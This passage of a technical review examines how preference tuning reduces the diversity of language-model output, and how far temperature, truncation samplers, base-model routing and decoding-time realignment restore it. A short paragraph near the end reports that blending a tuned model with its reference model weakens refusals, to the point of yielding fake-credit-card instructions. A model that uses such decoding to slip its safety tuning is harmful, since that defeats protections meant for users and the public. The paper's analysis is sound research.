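In their second task, which was closer to a single choice, the models had to say which of two animals, or which of two politicians, was more similar to a third. The score was the estimated probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. People scored 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The coefficient for temperature here was slightly negative, at −0.018.

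Preference tuning had a larger effect than temperature in both tasks, with coefficients of −0.495 for colours and −0.079 for similarity. The Gemma models were an exception on the colour task at higher temperatures. Most of the comparison models had already gone through instruction tuning, and the one true base model, Llama 2, gave too many invalid answers to include. The result therefore concerns the later stage, preference tuning.

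Jang and colleagues found a similar result with survey questions. They had GPT-4o answer five-point opinion questions in the role of 100 described people. In a separate test, they ran each of 100 person-question pairs 50 times, and 57 pairs produced the same answer every time. On 13 questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the distance from real survey results only from 0.479 to 0.463. Varying the order of the options and the phrasing of the question between calls reduced it to 0.374. The model's most likely answer evidently depended on how the question was presented, and changing the temperature does not change which answer is most likely.

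### When the order survives and when it changes

Raising the temperature can restore the base model's probabilities exactly if tuning worked like a single lower temperature, as in the example of the three capitals. If a reward has changed the order of the options, as in the earlier example with four answers, raising the temperature only moves the probabilities towards an even split.

The repair at T = 2.5 is what we would expect if tuning acted like a single lower temperature, although calibration curves can't confirm that tuning kept the answers in the same order on each question. Tuned models' preference for confident wording may reflect a change in order. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that even at the maximum temperature, language models used phrases that strengthen a claim more often than phrases that weaken it. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave strengthening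 phrases an average score of 0.82 and weakening phrases −1.86.

A reward difference of this size can make the tuned model prefer confident wording even if the base model slightly preferred to hedge. With β = 1, it would multiply the odds of confident wording over hedged wording by about 14, and a smaller β would multiply them by much more. Raising the sampling temperature shrinks that preference but never reverses it. But if the base model already preferred confident wording, tuning didn't change which wording ranked first, and a preference that persists at high temperature would not be evidence that tuning differs from lowering the temperature.

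## What happens to tuned models sampled at high temperature

A multiple-choice question limits the answer to a few options, but in ordinary text the model can sample any token in its vocabulary at every step. Sampling at a token temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether they are sensible alternatives or nonsense. A higher temperature can therefore reverse the effects of tuning only if the sensible alternatives become likely again before nonsense dominates the text.

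### Why the tail outgrows the alternatives

Suppose a tuned model gives its first choice for the next token a probability of 0.99 and a sensible alternative 0.009. It spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over 1,000 tail tokens, at 0.000001 each. Sampling at T = 2 takes the square root of each probability and then renormalizes. Before renormalizing, the first choice has a weight of 0.995, the alternative 0.095, and each tail token 0.001. The tail tokens have a combined weight of 1, so nearly half of all draws come from the tail.

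| Temperature | First choice | Sensible alternative | Whole tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.3 | 95.1% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 87.4% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 47.6% | 4.5% | 47.9% |
| 11.5 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |

Now suppose the base model has the same tail but gives the first choice a probability of 0.6 and the alternative 0.399. At T = 1, it samples the alternative about 40% of the time. The tuned model samples the alternative at most about 4.8% of the time, near T = 1.8. At higher temperatures that share falls as the tail's share grows. The tuned model would need a temperature of about 11.5 to match the base model's 1.5-to-1 odds between the two good tokens, and at that temperature almost every token it samples is junk from the tail.

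This would not happen if tuning were exactly like lowering the temperature. Cooling the base model enough to make those odds 110 to 1 would also have cut the probability of each tail token to about 10⁻⁶⁷, and reheating would then restore all the probabilities. Heating fails in the example because tuning widened the gap between two good tokens but left the tail unchanged. Real tuning may have a similar effect when the model is trained on sampled answers, because a token with a probability of one in a million hardly ever appears in them.

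### How one bad token leads to more

If each step has a 0.1% chance of producing a junk token, 67% of 400-token answers contain no junk tokens. If the chance is 1%, only 1.8% of answers contain none. In the example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 increases the chance from 0.1% to 1%.

One junk token need not ruin an answer, since a model can sometimes carry on as if nothing had happened. But it also makes the text so far stranger, which can make the next mistake more likely. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, describe this with a simple random process. If p is the current chance of an improper token, then the chance at the next step is

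1 − (1 − p)^α after an improper token, and p^α after a proper one

The exponent α is greater than 1, and the risk of a slip never falls below its starting value, which depends on the temperature. With α = 2 and a starting risk of 1%, one slip raises the risk to 2%, and the next proper token brings it back to 1%. With a starting risk of 10%, four slips in a row raise it to 81%, and a proper token then lowers it only to 66%. The probability that four slips in a row begin at any given step is about 0.4%, compared with less than one in a million when the starting risk is 1%. A moderate increase in temperature can therefore turn occasional slips into a collapse.

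Du and colleagues also separated the direct effect of temperature from the effect of the damaged text. As they raised the temperature, the average entropy of a model's next-token distribution rose slowly and then jumped. When they made the model follow the text it would have written at T = 0 and calculated the entropy at the same high temperatures, there was no comparable jump. Flattening the probabilities therefore explains only part of the jump, and most of it comes from the model having to continue text that has already gone wrong.

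### Thirteen tuned models from 0.7 to 1.3

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of this collapse, but it covers only tuned models. It sampled thirteen open models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The models answered 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with ten options. They had to reason in writing before answering, with a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro, and attempted each question three times at each temperature.

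On MMLU-Pro, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. The table gives the scores in percent for those six models, followed by three of the others.

| | Accuracy, T = 0.7 | Accuracy, T = 1.0 | Accuracy, T = 1.3 | Cut off at the limit, T = 0.7 | Cut off at the limit, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 11 | 86 |
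| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 10 | 92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3 | 59.3 | 32.7 | 29 | 43 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7 | 36.0 | 27.3 | 0 | 38 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3 | 40.7 | 22.0 | 47 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0 | 42.7 | 27.3 | 0 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 58.0 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3 | 64.7 | 60.0 | 9 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 10 | 12 |

At T = 1.3, the share of the fragile models' responses that ran to the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but the models did not give more wrong answers. One response from Llama-3.1-8B began with a sensible plan for an accounting problem and ended as a string of unrelated words. Llama-3.1-8B finished in the requested format in only 19 of 150 attempts at T = 1.3, but those answers were as accurate as the ones it gave to the same questions at T = 0. By contrast, Hermes-3-8B's finished answers were 16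 points less accurate than its T = 0 answers.

Responses can reach the limit for other reasons, so the cut-off rate alone doesn't measure how often they degenerate. La Rosa had another language model label a sample of responses, with the source model and temperature hidden. In that sample, all eight cut-off Llama-3.1-8B responses from T = 1.3 had degenerated, while all eight from T = 0.7 were coherent reasoning that needed more space. Responses can also fail to stop at very low temperatures. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that endless loops were most common at T = 0, and that for eight of the ten affected models they became steadily rarer up to T = 1.

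Scores fell more on the benchmark with longer answers, as expected if each sampled token adds some risk of error. At T = 0.7, the median response was 398 tokens long on MMLU-Pro and 212 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, only Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B lost more than 12 points. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so length may not fully explain the difference.

The collapse doesn't seem to be a software fault, since Llama-3.2-3B lost about as much when La Rosa ran it at full precision in a different program. The 50 MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 43 points on a second set from all 14 subjects. Even the "robust" models can fail at higher temperatures. At T = 2, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B all scored zero on MMLU-Pro. Discarding the tail before each draw recovered most of the accuracy the fragile models lost at T = 1.3, which supports the view that tail tokens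 caused the collapse.

Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are the most informative pair, because different developers tuned them from the same base model. Their accuracy was similar at T = 0.7, but by T = 1.3 Hermes-3-8B had lost 19 points and Llama-3.1-8B had lost 38. The 95% confidence intervals for these losses, 10 to 29 and 28 to 48, barely overlap. The tuning recipe therefore seems to affect how much accuracy a model loses at high temperature. La Rosa didn't test the base model, so the experiment can't show whether either recipe made it more or less sensitive to temperature.

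The result for Llama-3.1-8B is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the strict claim that tuning only lowers the temperature. If the tuned model behaved like its base at T = 0.5, sampling it at T = 1.3 would be the same as sampling the base at T = 0.65. The base would have to write runaway text most of the time at a temperature that usually makes text more coherent. The same problem arises for any equivalent temperature below about 0.77, because 1.3 times that temperature is still below 1.

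### Whether base models tolerate more heat

The strict claim implies that tuned models should break down at higher temperatures than base models, although some people might conclude the opposite from these collapses. A tuned model that behaves like its base at T = 0.5 should tolerate exactly twice the temperature that its base does.

Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, reports that tuning makes models more robust. He gave three models 240 short arithmetic problems at T = 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The accuracy of OLMoE-7B, a base model, fell from 5.8% at T = 0 to 3.8% at T = 1.0. The two instruction-tuned models hardly changed. Qwen2.5-3B went from 11.7% to 12.1%, and Mixtral-8x7B from 30.4% to 30.3%.

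This is weak evidence about tuning because the three models differ in size and architecture as well as in training. OLMoE and Mixtral are sparse models, which use only part of the network for each token, while Qwen is dense and uses all of it. Grover acknowledges that without a dense base model he can't completely separate the effect of tuning from that of architecture. Comparing OLMoE with its own tuned version would have been more direct.

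The base model also started with a very low score and dropped by only about five problems out of 240. The model almost never followed the instruction to write only a number, and Grover graded the first whole number in each response. If the model began by repeating the problem, he would have graded the wrong number. Most importantly, the experiment stopped at T = 1, so it provides no direct evidence about higher temperatures.

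Du and colleagues tested better-matched pairs of base and tuned models. They sampled each model at a range of temperatures and recorded which temperatures gave an accuracy within two percentage points of the best. On the MATH competition problems, they took the most common of 128 answers as the model's answer. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, a model succeeded if any of its 128 programs passed the tests. The table gives the highest temperature at which each model's accuracy was within two points of the best.

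| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| **MATH** | | |
| Mistral-7B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Llemma-7B | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| **MBPP** | | |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Yi-Coder-9B | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The tuned model tolerated a higher temperature than its base in seven of the eleven pairs and the same temperature in the other four. The Mistral, Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2 pairs are general-purpose models, while the others, including the two with the largest gaps on MATH, specialize in mathematics or code. Du and colleagues suggest that how closely a model's training matches the task matters most. Among three Mistral models they compared on MATH, the best temperatures were lowest for the base model, higher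 for the instruct model and highest for one fine-tuned on mathematics.

These limits mark where accuracy starts to fall, not where the models break down, and drawing 128 answers hides many individual failures. On MATH, Du and colleagues also allowed only the 20 likeliest tokens at each step, which removes most of the tail. They did not restrict tokens this way on MBPP, and the tuned models still did at least as well there as their base models. Differences in the prompts also complicate the comparison, because only some models received worked examples.

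Reinforcement learning can also make a model perform better at high temperatures. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the base model's reasoning scores dropped above T = 1 as its text became more random and less coherent, while the trained model's scores stayed fairly stable. Some trained models work well at temperatures that would severely degrade Llama-3.1-8B's output. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested Polaris-4B-Preview on a mathematics competition at T = 1.4, with a limit of 96,000 tokens. Polaris was trained with reinforcement learning starting from Qwen3-4B, and it consistently beat that model when both had the same number of attempts. Qwen3-4B had already been tuned, so the comparison covers only the last stage of training.

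The effect of raising the temperature also depends on the type of training. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) studied models trained to make their own output more concentrated, without a reward for correct answers. Their average score on four mathematics tests fell steadily as the sampling temperature rose, while the scores of models trained by reinforcement learning often improved. Entropy minimization is close to pure sharpening, so a higher temperature should undo its gains. If reinforcement learning had also only lowered the temperature, its gains should have been undone as well.

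The paired evidence therefore counts against the idea that tuned models generally break down sooner than their base models, at least on mathematics and code. It also fits La Rosa's results, because a recipe can produce a model that is more fragile than other tuned models but no more fragile than its base. Stories and conversation may be different, because they have many acceptable continuations and a test for a correct final answer can miss a gradual loss of quality. *Beacon* (2025), which tests whether models flatter users, found that style and tone changed at moderate temperatures and the format of the answers collapsed at high ones.

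### Breaking down before the variety returns

Whether raising the sampling temperature can reverse tuning depends on whether the tuned model's variety matches that of the base model at T = 1 before its text breaks down. Comparing the two models' breakdown temperatures does not test this, because the tuned model can break down at a higher temperature than the base model but still before its variety matches the base model's.

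In the example with 1,000 tail tokens, suppose text becomes unusable when 5% of tokens come from the tail. The tuned model reaches that point at T = 1.41 and the base model at T = 1.43, so they are about equally robust to high temperature. But even at T = 1.41, the tuned model gives the sensible alternative a probability of only about 3%, compared with 39.9% for the base model at T = 1.

If tuning had also made each tail token a hundred times rarer, the tuned model would tolerate temperatures up to about T = 1.88, well beyond the base model's limit. Even at that temperature, the alternative would have a probability of only about 7%, so the added robustness would not restore the lost variety.

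*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) tested at what temperature base and tuned Qwen models broke down on an open-ended task, writing reader comments on news articles. The prompt included example comments. The researchers raised the temperature and read the results to judge when comments became incoherent or irrelevant to the article. To measure variety, they grouped comments that a language model judged to make a similar point, then calculated the entropy of the groups.

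The tuned models had much lower semantic diversity than the base models. If that gap lasted until the comments became incoherent, raising the temperature failed to restore the base models' diversity while the comments were still usable. The temperature thresholds for incoherence are rough, because they depend on the researchers' own reading of comments on one task. Some such judgement is necessary, though, because incoherent comments can form their own groups and inflate the diversity score.

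More random wording does not always produce more variety in meaning. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared separate runs of conversations between language models. At T = 2, some model families wrote fragmented text, yet their runs differed unexpectedly little in meaning. The paper suggests that models can no longer develop distinct ideas once a conversation loses coherence. Other families behaved differently, so the paper cautions against treating this as a general effect of temperature.

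Theory gives a reason to expect that raising the temperature will restore only some diversity. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to compare a model with a target distribution, such as human writing. Precision is the share of the model's text that is plausible under the target, and recall is the share of the target that the model's text covers. Unlike entropy, recall does not rise just because the model produces more implausible text.

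In most contexts, grammar and meaning rule out nearly all tokens, but a language model gives every token some probability. As the temperature rises without limit, all tokens become equally likely. If 100 of 50,000 tokens are acceptable at each step, the chance of drawing ten acceptable tokens in a row is then about one in 10²⁷, so precision and recall both fall sharply.

Verine and colleagues analyse lower temperatures in a simplified case, where the same number of tokens is acceptable at every step and the model makes errors at only two positions. As the temperature rises, precision falls, while recall commonly rises to a peak and then falls, eventually below its level at T = 1. The sensible alternative in the example follows the same pattern as recall, peaking at 4.8% near T = 1.8.

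They conclude that temperature can adjust a model effectively only if the model learned broad coverage in training. Lowering the temperature of a broad model can make its text more precise, but raising it for a narrow model may not make that model broad. Their analysis covers language models in general, not tuning in particular. Applied to tuning, it suggests that lowering a base model's temperature may imitate tuning better than raising a tuned model's temperature reverses it.

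Raising the temperature restores a tuned model's entropy more easily than its coverage, the range of solutions it can reach. On one set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues measured an output entropy of about 0.47 for a base Qwen2.5-7B model sampled at T = 0.6. The version trained by reinforcement learning had an entropy of 0.22 at the same temperature. Raising its temperature to 0.9 brought its entropy up to the base model's. But equal average entropy doesn't mean that the two models are uncertain at the same points or that they reach the same range of solutions.

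*What RL Brings to Reasoning* measured the range of solutions more directly, by counting how many of 120 competition problems a model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Raising the temperature of a trained Qwen3-4B model from 0.6 to 0.8 lowered its score from 61.4% to 59.1%. Combining it with its base model raised the score to 67.5%. The combined method sampled from the base model where the two models agreed and used the trained model's most likely token elsewhere. The base model's probabilities therefore led to solutions that the trained model had not found at a slightly higher temperature. All these temperatures were below 1, so the tail probably had little effect, and the experiment doesn't show what a higher temperature would have done.

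The tuned Llama 2 model's results in Sumita and colleagues' temperature sweep suggest that raising the temperature can recover some variety without ruining the text. But their area score doesn't show whether the tuned model matched the base model's variety while still producing better text.

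## How much lost diversity decoding can bring back

A user who wants more variety from a tuned model without retraining it can raise the temperature, exclude the least likely tokens before each draw, or use the base model to help generate the answer. The first two methods use only the tuned model, so they can recover only variety that its probabilities still contain. Using the base model can also restore preferences that tuning reversed, but it requires running a second model.

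### Raising the temperature and voting

Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, measured the gains and losses from a higher temperature on the same scale. They sampled many answers to each of 120 open-ended requests from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small tuned model. To choose one answer per request, they converted the answers into embeddings, grouped similar ones and took the most central answer in the largest group. GPT-4o-mini then scored the chosen answer from 1 to 10.

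Voting can help only if the answers differ, and the tuned model's answers hardly differed at T = 1. For a typical prompt, the largest group held 97% of the tuned model's answers, compared with 38% of the base model's. The paper reports eight samples per prompt for both figures, but a median of 97% is impossible with eight. The tuned figure probably comes from the main run's 64 samples, so the comparison is approximate. The grouping also counts answers that share a template as alike, even if they differ in substance.

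At T = 1, voting improved the score by 0.22 points over a single answer. At T = 1.5, the gain was 0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.42), so the benefit may have been zero. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the score of a single answer by 0.81, so voting at T = 1.5 scored 0.64 below a single answer at T = 1.

This is good evidence that raising a small tuned model's temperature is a poor way to get one better answer. But voting is a harsh test of variety because it keeps only the most common kind of answer, while someone who wanted ten ideas would read them all. Voting over the base model's more varied answers also scored below a single answer from the tuned model, but the base model received no chat formatting, and the grader may have penalized its style as well as its content.

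The same tuned model gained much more from voting on mathematics. On 200 competition problems, accuracy rose from 59% with one answer to 67.5% with a vote over 32. Its answers varied enough for voting to correct some errors, so the narrowing on open-ended requests isn't equally strong on every task.

### Discarding the tail before each draw

Truncation samplers try to make a high temperature usable by removing the tokens that ruin the text. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction m of the most likely token's:

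keep v if p(v) ≥ m · max_w p(w)

Both rules then rescale the surviving probabilities to add up to 1. The difference between the rules matters most when the model is confident. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the model predicts what is refracted, reflected and dispersed to form a rainbow, and gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. Raising the temperature to 3 lowers this to 34.4%. Top-p brings it back up only to 38.2%, because it keeps many poor tokens to reach the required total probability. Min-p keeps only two candidates, "light" at 80.9% and "sunlight" at 19.1%.

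The earlier example of a tuned model with 1,000 tail tokens shows how far truncation can restore variety. The tuned model gives its first choice a probability of 99% and a sensible alternative 0.9%, while the base model gives them 60% and 39.9%. In the table, the temperature is raised before truncation.

| Tuned model sampled with | First choice | Sensible alternative | Whole tail |
|---|---|---|---|
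| T = 1 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| T = 2 | 47.6% | 4.5% | 47.9% |
| T = 2, top-p of 0.9 | 52.9% | 5.0% | 42.1% |
| T = 2, min-p of 0.05 | 91.3% | 8.7% | 0% |
| T = 4.6, min-p of 0.05 | 73.5% | 26.5% | 0% |

Min-p does much better than top-p here, but 26.5% is about the most it can reach with this threshold. Heating brings the tail tokens closer in probability to the first choice, and at T = 4.7 they all pass the threshold and take about 97% of the draws. In general, min-p with threshold m after heating keeps the same tokens as min-p with threshold m^T before heating, so the rule becomes more permissive as the temperature rises. Truncating before heating avoids this, but a threshold of 0.05 would then permanently delete the sensible alternative, because 0.9% is less than a twentieth of 99%.

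Applying a lower threshold first would keep the alternative and remove the tail. Raising the temperature to T = 11.5 would then restore the base model's odds between the two good tokens. But that temperature would suit only this step, and neither the threshold nor the temperature can change the probability ranking of the remaining tokens.

La Rosa tested whether truncation prevents the accuracy loss described in the previous section. On four fragile models at T = 1.3, the best sampler for each model and task restored accuracy to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. A user who had to pick a sampler in advance would probably recover less. On six models whose accuracy had held, no sampler clearly improved on plain sampling at T = 0.7 or T = 1. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, although, given the uncertainty, the true gain could be up to 9.

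These results concern accuracy, and La Rosa did not measure diversity. A sampler that kept only the most likely token would also prevent a collapse, but it would give the same answer every time. Nguyen and colleagues note that a min-p threshold of 0.5 or more can protect benchmark scores at very high temperatures but usually reduces diversity.

Min-p with a normal threshold does not fully preserve accuracy either. The table shows the percentage scores that Nguyen and colleagues report for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test.

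| | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, min-p scored 24.6% at T = 3 and plain sampling scored 0.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so the min-p result shows that the model could still name an option at that temperature, but not that it could reason.

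### Whether people see more variety with min-p

Nguyen and colleagues also had people rate text for quality and diversity, and reported that min-p consistently beat top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the ratings in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disagreed. The original analysis had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data. It had also pooled all the settings into a single test, and in one of those settings top-p used a p of only 0.1, which makes its text very repetitive.

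Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with plain sampling and with top-p on quality and diversity, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Min-p was significantly better in five of these 12 tests. After a strict correction for multiple testing, its only significant advantage was in quality against plain sampling at T = 3, and none of the six diversity tests was significant. With this correction and 53 raters, the tests could have missed a modest benefit, but they don't support a claim that min-p is consistently better.

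A second human study by Nguyen and colleagues, which used complete stories and different settings, casts more doubt on restoring variety by raising the temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the setting meant to encourage diversity, min-p beat the other samplers at T = 2, but readers rated its T = 2 text lower on both quality and diversity than its T = 1 text.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a large sweep on GSM8K, trying the same number of settings for each sampler at temperatures from 0 to 3. The best scores were nearly the same for all samplers. Because each sampler could use its best temperature, this comparison provides little evidence about which one works best for a user who needs a high temperature. They accept that the data are weak evidence of a benefit from min-p at high temperatures.

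Wang and colleagues measured repetition more directly in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by comparing answers to the same open-ended request. They counted answers as diverse if their similarity was below 0.6. Only 5% of generations under top-p and 8% under min-p were that dissimilar, so most answers remained close to one another even with min-p.

### Letting the base model write some of the words

The base model still has the variety that tuning removed, and many developers publish it alongside the tuned version. Wang and colleagues use both in a method called Base-Aligned Model Collaboration, or BACo. They started from the two Llama-3-8B models described earlier, of which the base gave 3.15 times as many distinct answers and the tuned one earned 5.95 times the average reward. (The second ratio means less than the first, because the reward scale has no natural zero.)

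BACo runs the two models side by side and decides which one supplies each word. In the best version, the tuned model writes whenever its most likely next token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the decision depends on the base model's confidence:

use the base model if max_v p_base(v) < γ, and the tuned model if not

A low maximum suggests that several continuations are plausible, so the text can branch there. Raising the threshold γ lets the base model write more of the words and usually makes the answers more varied. The models can swap only at word boundaries, because switching mid-word could produce a misspelling.

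In the example with 1,000 tail tokens, the base model's top probability is 60%. If γ is 0.7, that falls below the threshold, so the token is drawn from the base model, with the sensible alternative at its original 39.9% and the tail at 0.1%. Routing can therefore restore both the order and the odds of the base model's choices at such a step. But the base model may be uncertain because there are several good options or because it never learned which option is good, and routing doesn't distinguish between these cases. It would bring the alternative back even if tuning had suppressed it for a sound reason.

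On NoveltyBench, BACo's area under the curve of quality against semantic diversity averaged 0.452, more than three times the area for a temperature sweep of either model alone. On the 70-billion-parameter model, 15% of BACo's generations fell below the similarity threshold when γ was set so that its average reward matched min-p's. That was almost twice min-p's share.

Much of this improvement seems to come simply from including the base model. Choosing between the two models at random gave an area of 0.409, close to the best rule's. Wang and colleagues argue that random switching mainly varies the wording, and on one measure of variety in meaning it contributed nothing to the best trade-offs. Pairing two tuned models under the best rule gave an area of only 0.006. The second tuned model was also larger, so the pairings differ in more than tuning, but the difference in area is too big to dismiss.

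Four annotators judged BACo's answers more diverse than the tuned model's in 79% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 64% on WildChat, a set of real user requests. They also rated BACo's quality higher, at 4.04 against 2.83 out of 5 on NoveltyBench, even though a reward model had scored the two about equally. The human ratings and the reward model's scores evidently reflect different things, which is a reason for caution about the quality scores in the automatic curves.

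With BACo, one of the models may end the answer too early when γ is high. The base model also contributes most at the beginning of an answer. This suits a story, where the characters must stay consistent, but not a list whose last item should be as inventive as its first.

### Mixing the two models' predictions

Decoding-time realignment also runs two models, but it blends their probabilities at every token instead of choosing between them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derive the blend from the exponential tilt. If π* is a model tuned with penalty weight β, dividing it by the reference model leaves exp(r(y)/β), up to a constant. Raising this ratio to a power λ changes the strength of the reward, and multiplying by the reference model again gives

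π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π*(y) / π_ref(y)]^λ = π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π*(y)^λ

Ideal training with a penalty weight of β/λ would have produced this model. Setting λ = 1 gives the tuned model, λ = 0 gives the reference model, and λ = 0.5 has the same effect as doubling β. The user needs only the two models, not the reward.

Sampling the tuned model at a sequence temperature of 1/λ gives π*(y)^λ without the factor π_ref(y)^(1−λ). Mixing includes that factor, which restores the reference model's own preferences to full strength, so mixing weakens only the reward. The table applies both methods to the earlier example with four answers, starting from the model tuned with β = 0.5.

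| | Tuned model (λ = 1) | Mixed, λ = 0.5 | Mixed, λ = 0.25 | Reference (λ = 0) | Tuned model heated to τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.048 | 0.186 | 0.293 | 0.400 | 0.129 |
| Answer B | 0.268 | 0.379 | 0.362 | 0.300 | 0.304 |
| Answer C | 0.024 | 0.093 | 0.146 | 0.200 | 0.091 |
| Answer D | 0.660 | 0.343 | 0.199 | 0.100 | 0.476 |
| Average reward | 1.59 | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
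| Entropy (nats) | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.20 |

As λ falls, answer B overtakes D, and A eventually returns to first place, which raising the temperature could never achieve. At λ = 0.25, the mixture is slightly more varied than the reference model and still has a higher average reward.

For long answers, software can't compute the mixture over whole answers, so Liu and colleagues apply it token by token. They add λ times the tuned model's raw scores to (1 − λ) times the reference model's, convert the result to probabilities and draw a token. This renormalizes at every step, so it only approximates the whole-answer formula, much as token temperature differs from sequence temperature. But it doesn't inflate the tail. In the example with 1,000 tail tokens, mixing with λ = 0.1 gives the sensible alternative about 30% and leaves the tail at about 0.1%, because both models assign equally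 low probabilities to the tail tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training summarization models at several values of β and comparing them with mixtures imitating the same values. A language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures performed about as well as the retrained models, even for λ above 1, where the mixture exaggerates the effect of tuning. In other experiments, very high λ produced incoherent text.

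They measured rewards, win rates and answer length but not diversity, so the recovery of variety is a prediction from the formula. Wang and colleagues' baselines included a related method, ensembling, which merged the two models' next-token probabilities before sampling each token. Their best ensemble supplied only 1.5% of the best trade-offs between quality and diversity. This is weak evidence against mixing, because they did not report a full curve for the ensembles, and a method tested at few settings can't supply many of the best trade-offs.

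Mixing also undoes the useful effects of tuning. Liu and colleagues asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 1 the output was a warning that this was a crime. At λ = 1/6 it combined disapproval with a general overview, and at λ = 0 it gave instructions. A user who wants more varied holiday suggestions might also have to accept weaker refusals, unless λ varies with the request.

Liu and colleagues normally use the model after supervised fine-tuning as the reference model, so λ = 0 restores none of the variety lost in that stage. A user could mix in the original base model instead, but the result would no longer correspond to a different β, because supervised fine-tuning has no β.

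Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory needed. Averaging their weights needs less of both, but Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains one model to imitate the mixed predictions, which removes the decoding overhead but requires training. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) aims to build the same control into a single model without distillation.

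### Comparing decoding with training for variety

Slocum and colleagues compared ordinary DPO models, sampled at raised token temperatures, with models trained towards a higher sequence temperature by the method described earlier. Their experiments show how much coherent variety is possible when models are trained for it.

In one test, models wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. At T = 1, the DPO model's stories were fluent but often repeated the doctor's name and her relationship to the patient. At T = 1.4, the stories varied more, but many contained strings that weren't words, and one of the published examples ends in fragments of computer code. A model trained for a sequence temperature of 2 gave a similar increase in variety with far fewer such errors. It still made some mistakes, as in a story where a doctor sits beside her unconscious sister and the next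 sentence introduces an estranged brother with little explanation.

In a broader comparison, Slocum and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Mistral-7B-Instruct on the same preference data, then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity, giving nine curves. They varied the DPO model's token temperature from 1 to 1.5 and the other models' sequence temperature from 1 to 11. Training for variety did better than raising the token temperature alone on all nine curves, and better than every truncation sampler on six. On the other three, at least one truncation sampler did at least as well.

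The mathematics results are closer. Slocum and colleagues drew 128 answers to each problem and counted it as solved if any was correct. Ordinary DPO at T = 1 did best on easy and medium problems, where a model gains little from trying unusual approaches. On the hardest GSM8K problems, training for variety beat DPO at T = 1 by 10% and heated DPO by 4%, so heating gave a little over half of the improvement. The model trained for variety needed 84 samples to match DPO at T = 1 with 128, and 106 to match heated DPO. But only a modest increase in temperature helped, and at T = 1.2 DPO did poorly on almost every group of problems.

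Both kinds of model learned from the same preferences, so better information about what people like doesn't explain the gap. The gap suggests that training could produce a fluent, varied distribution that raising the finished DPO model's temperature could not. Unlikely tokens in the tail caused part of the gap, since truncation closed it on some curves. The rest probably comes from how DPO changed the relative probabilities of good answers, which a token-by-token sampling rule can't undo using only the DPO model.

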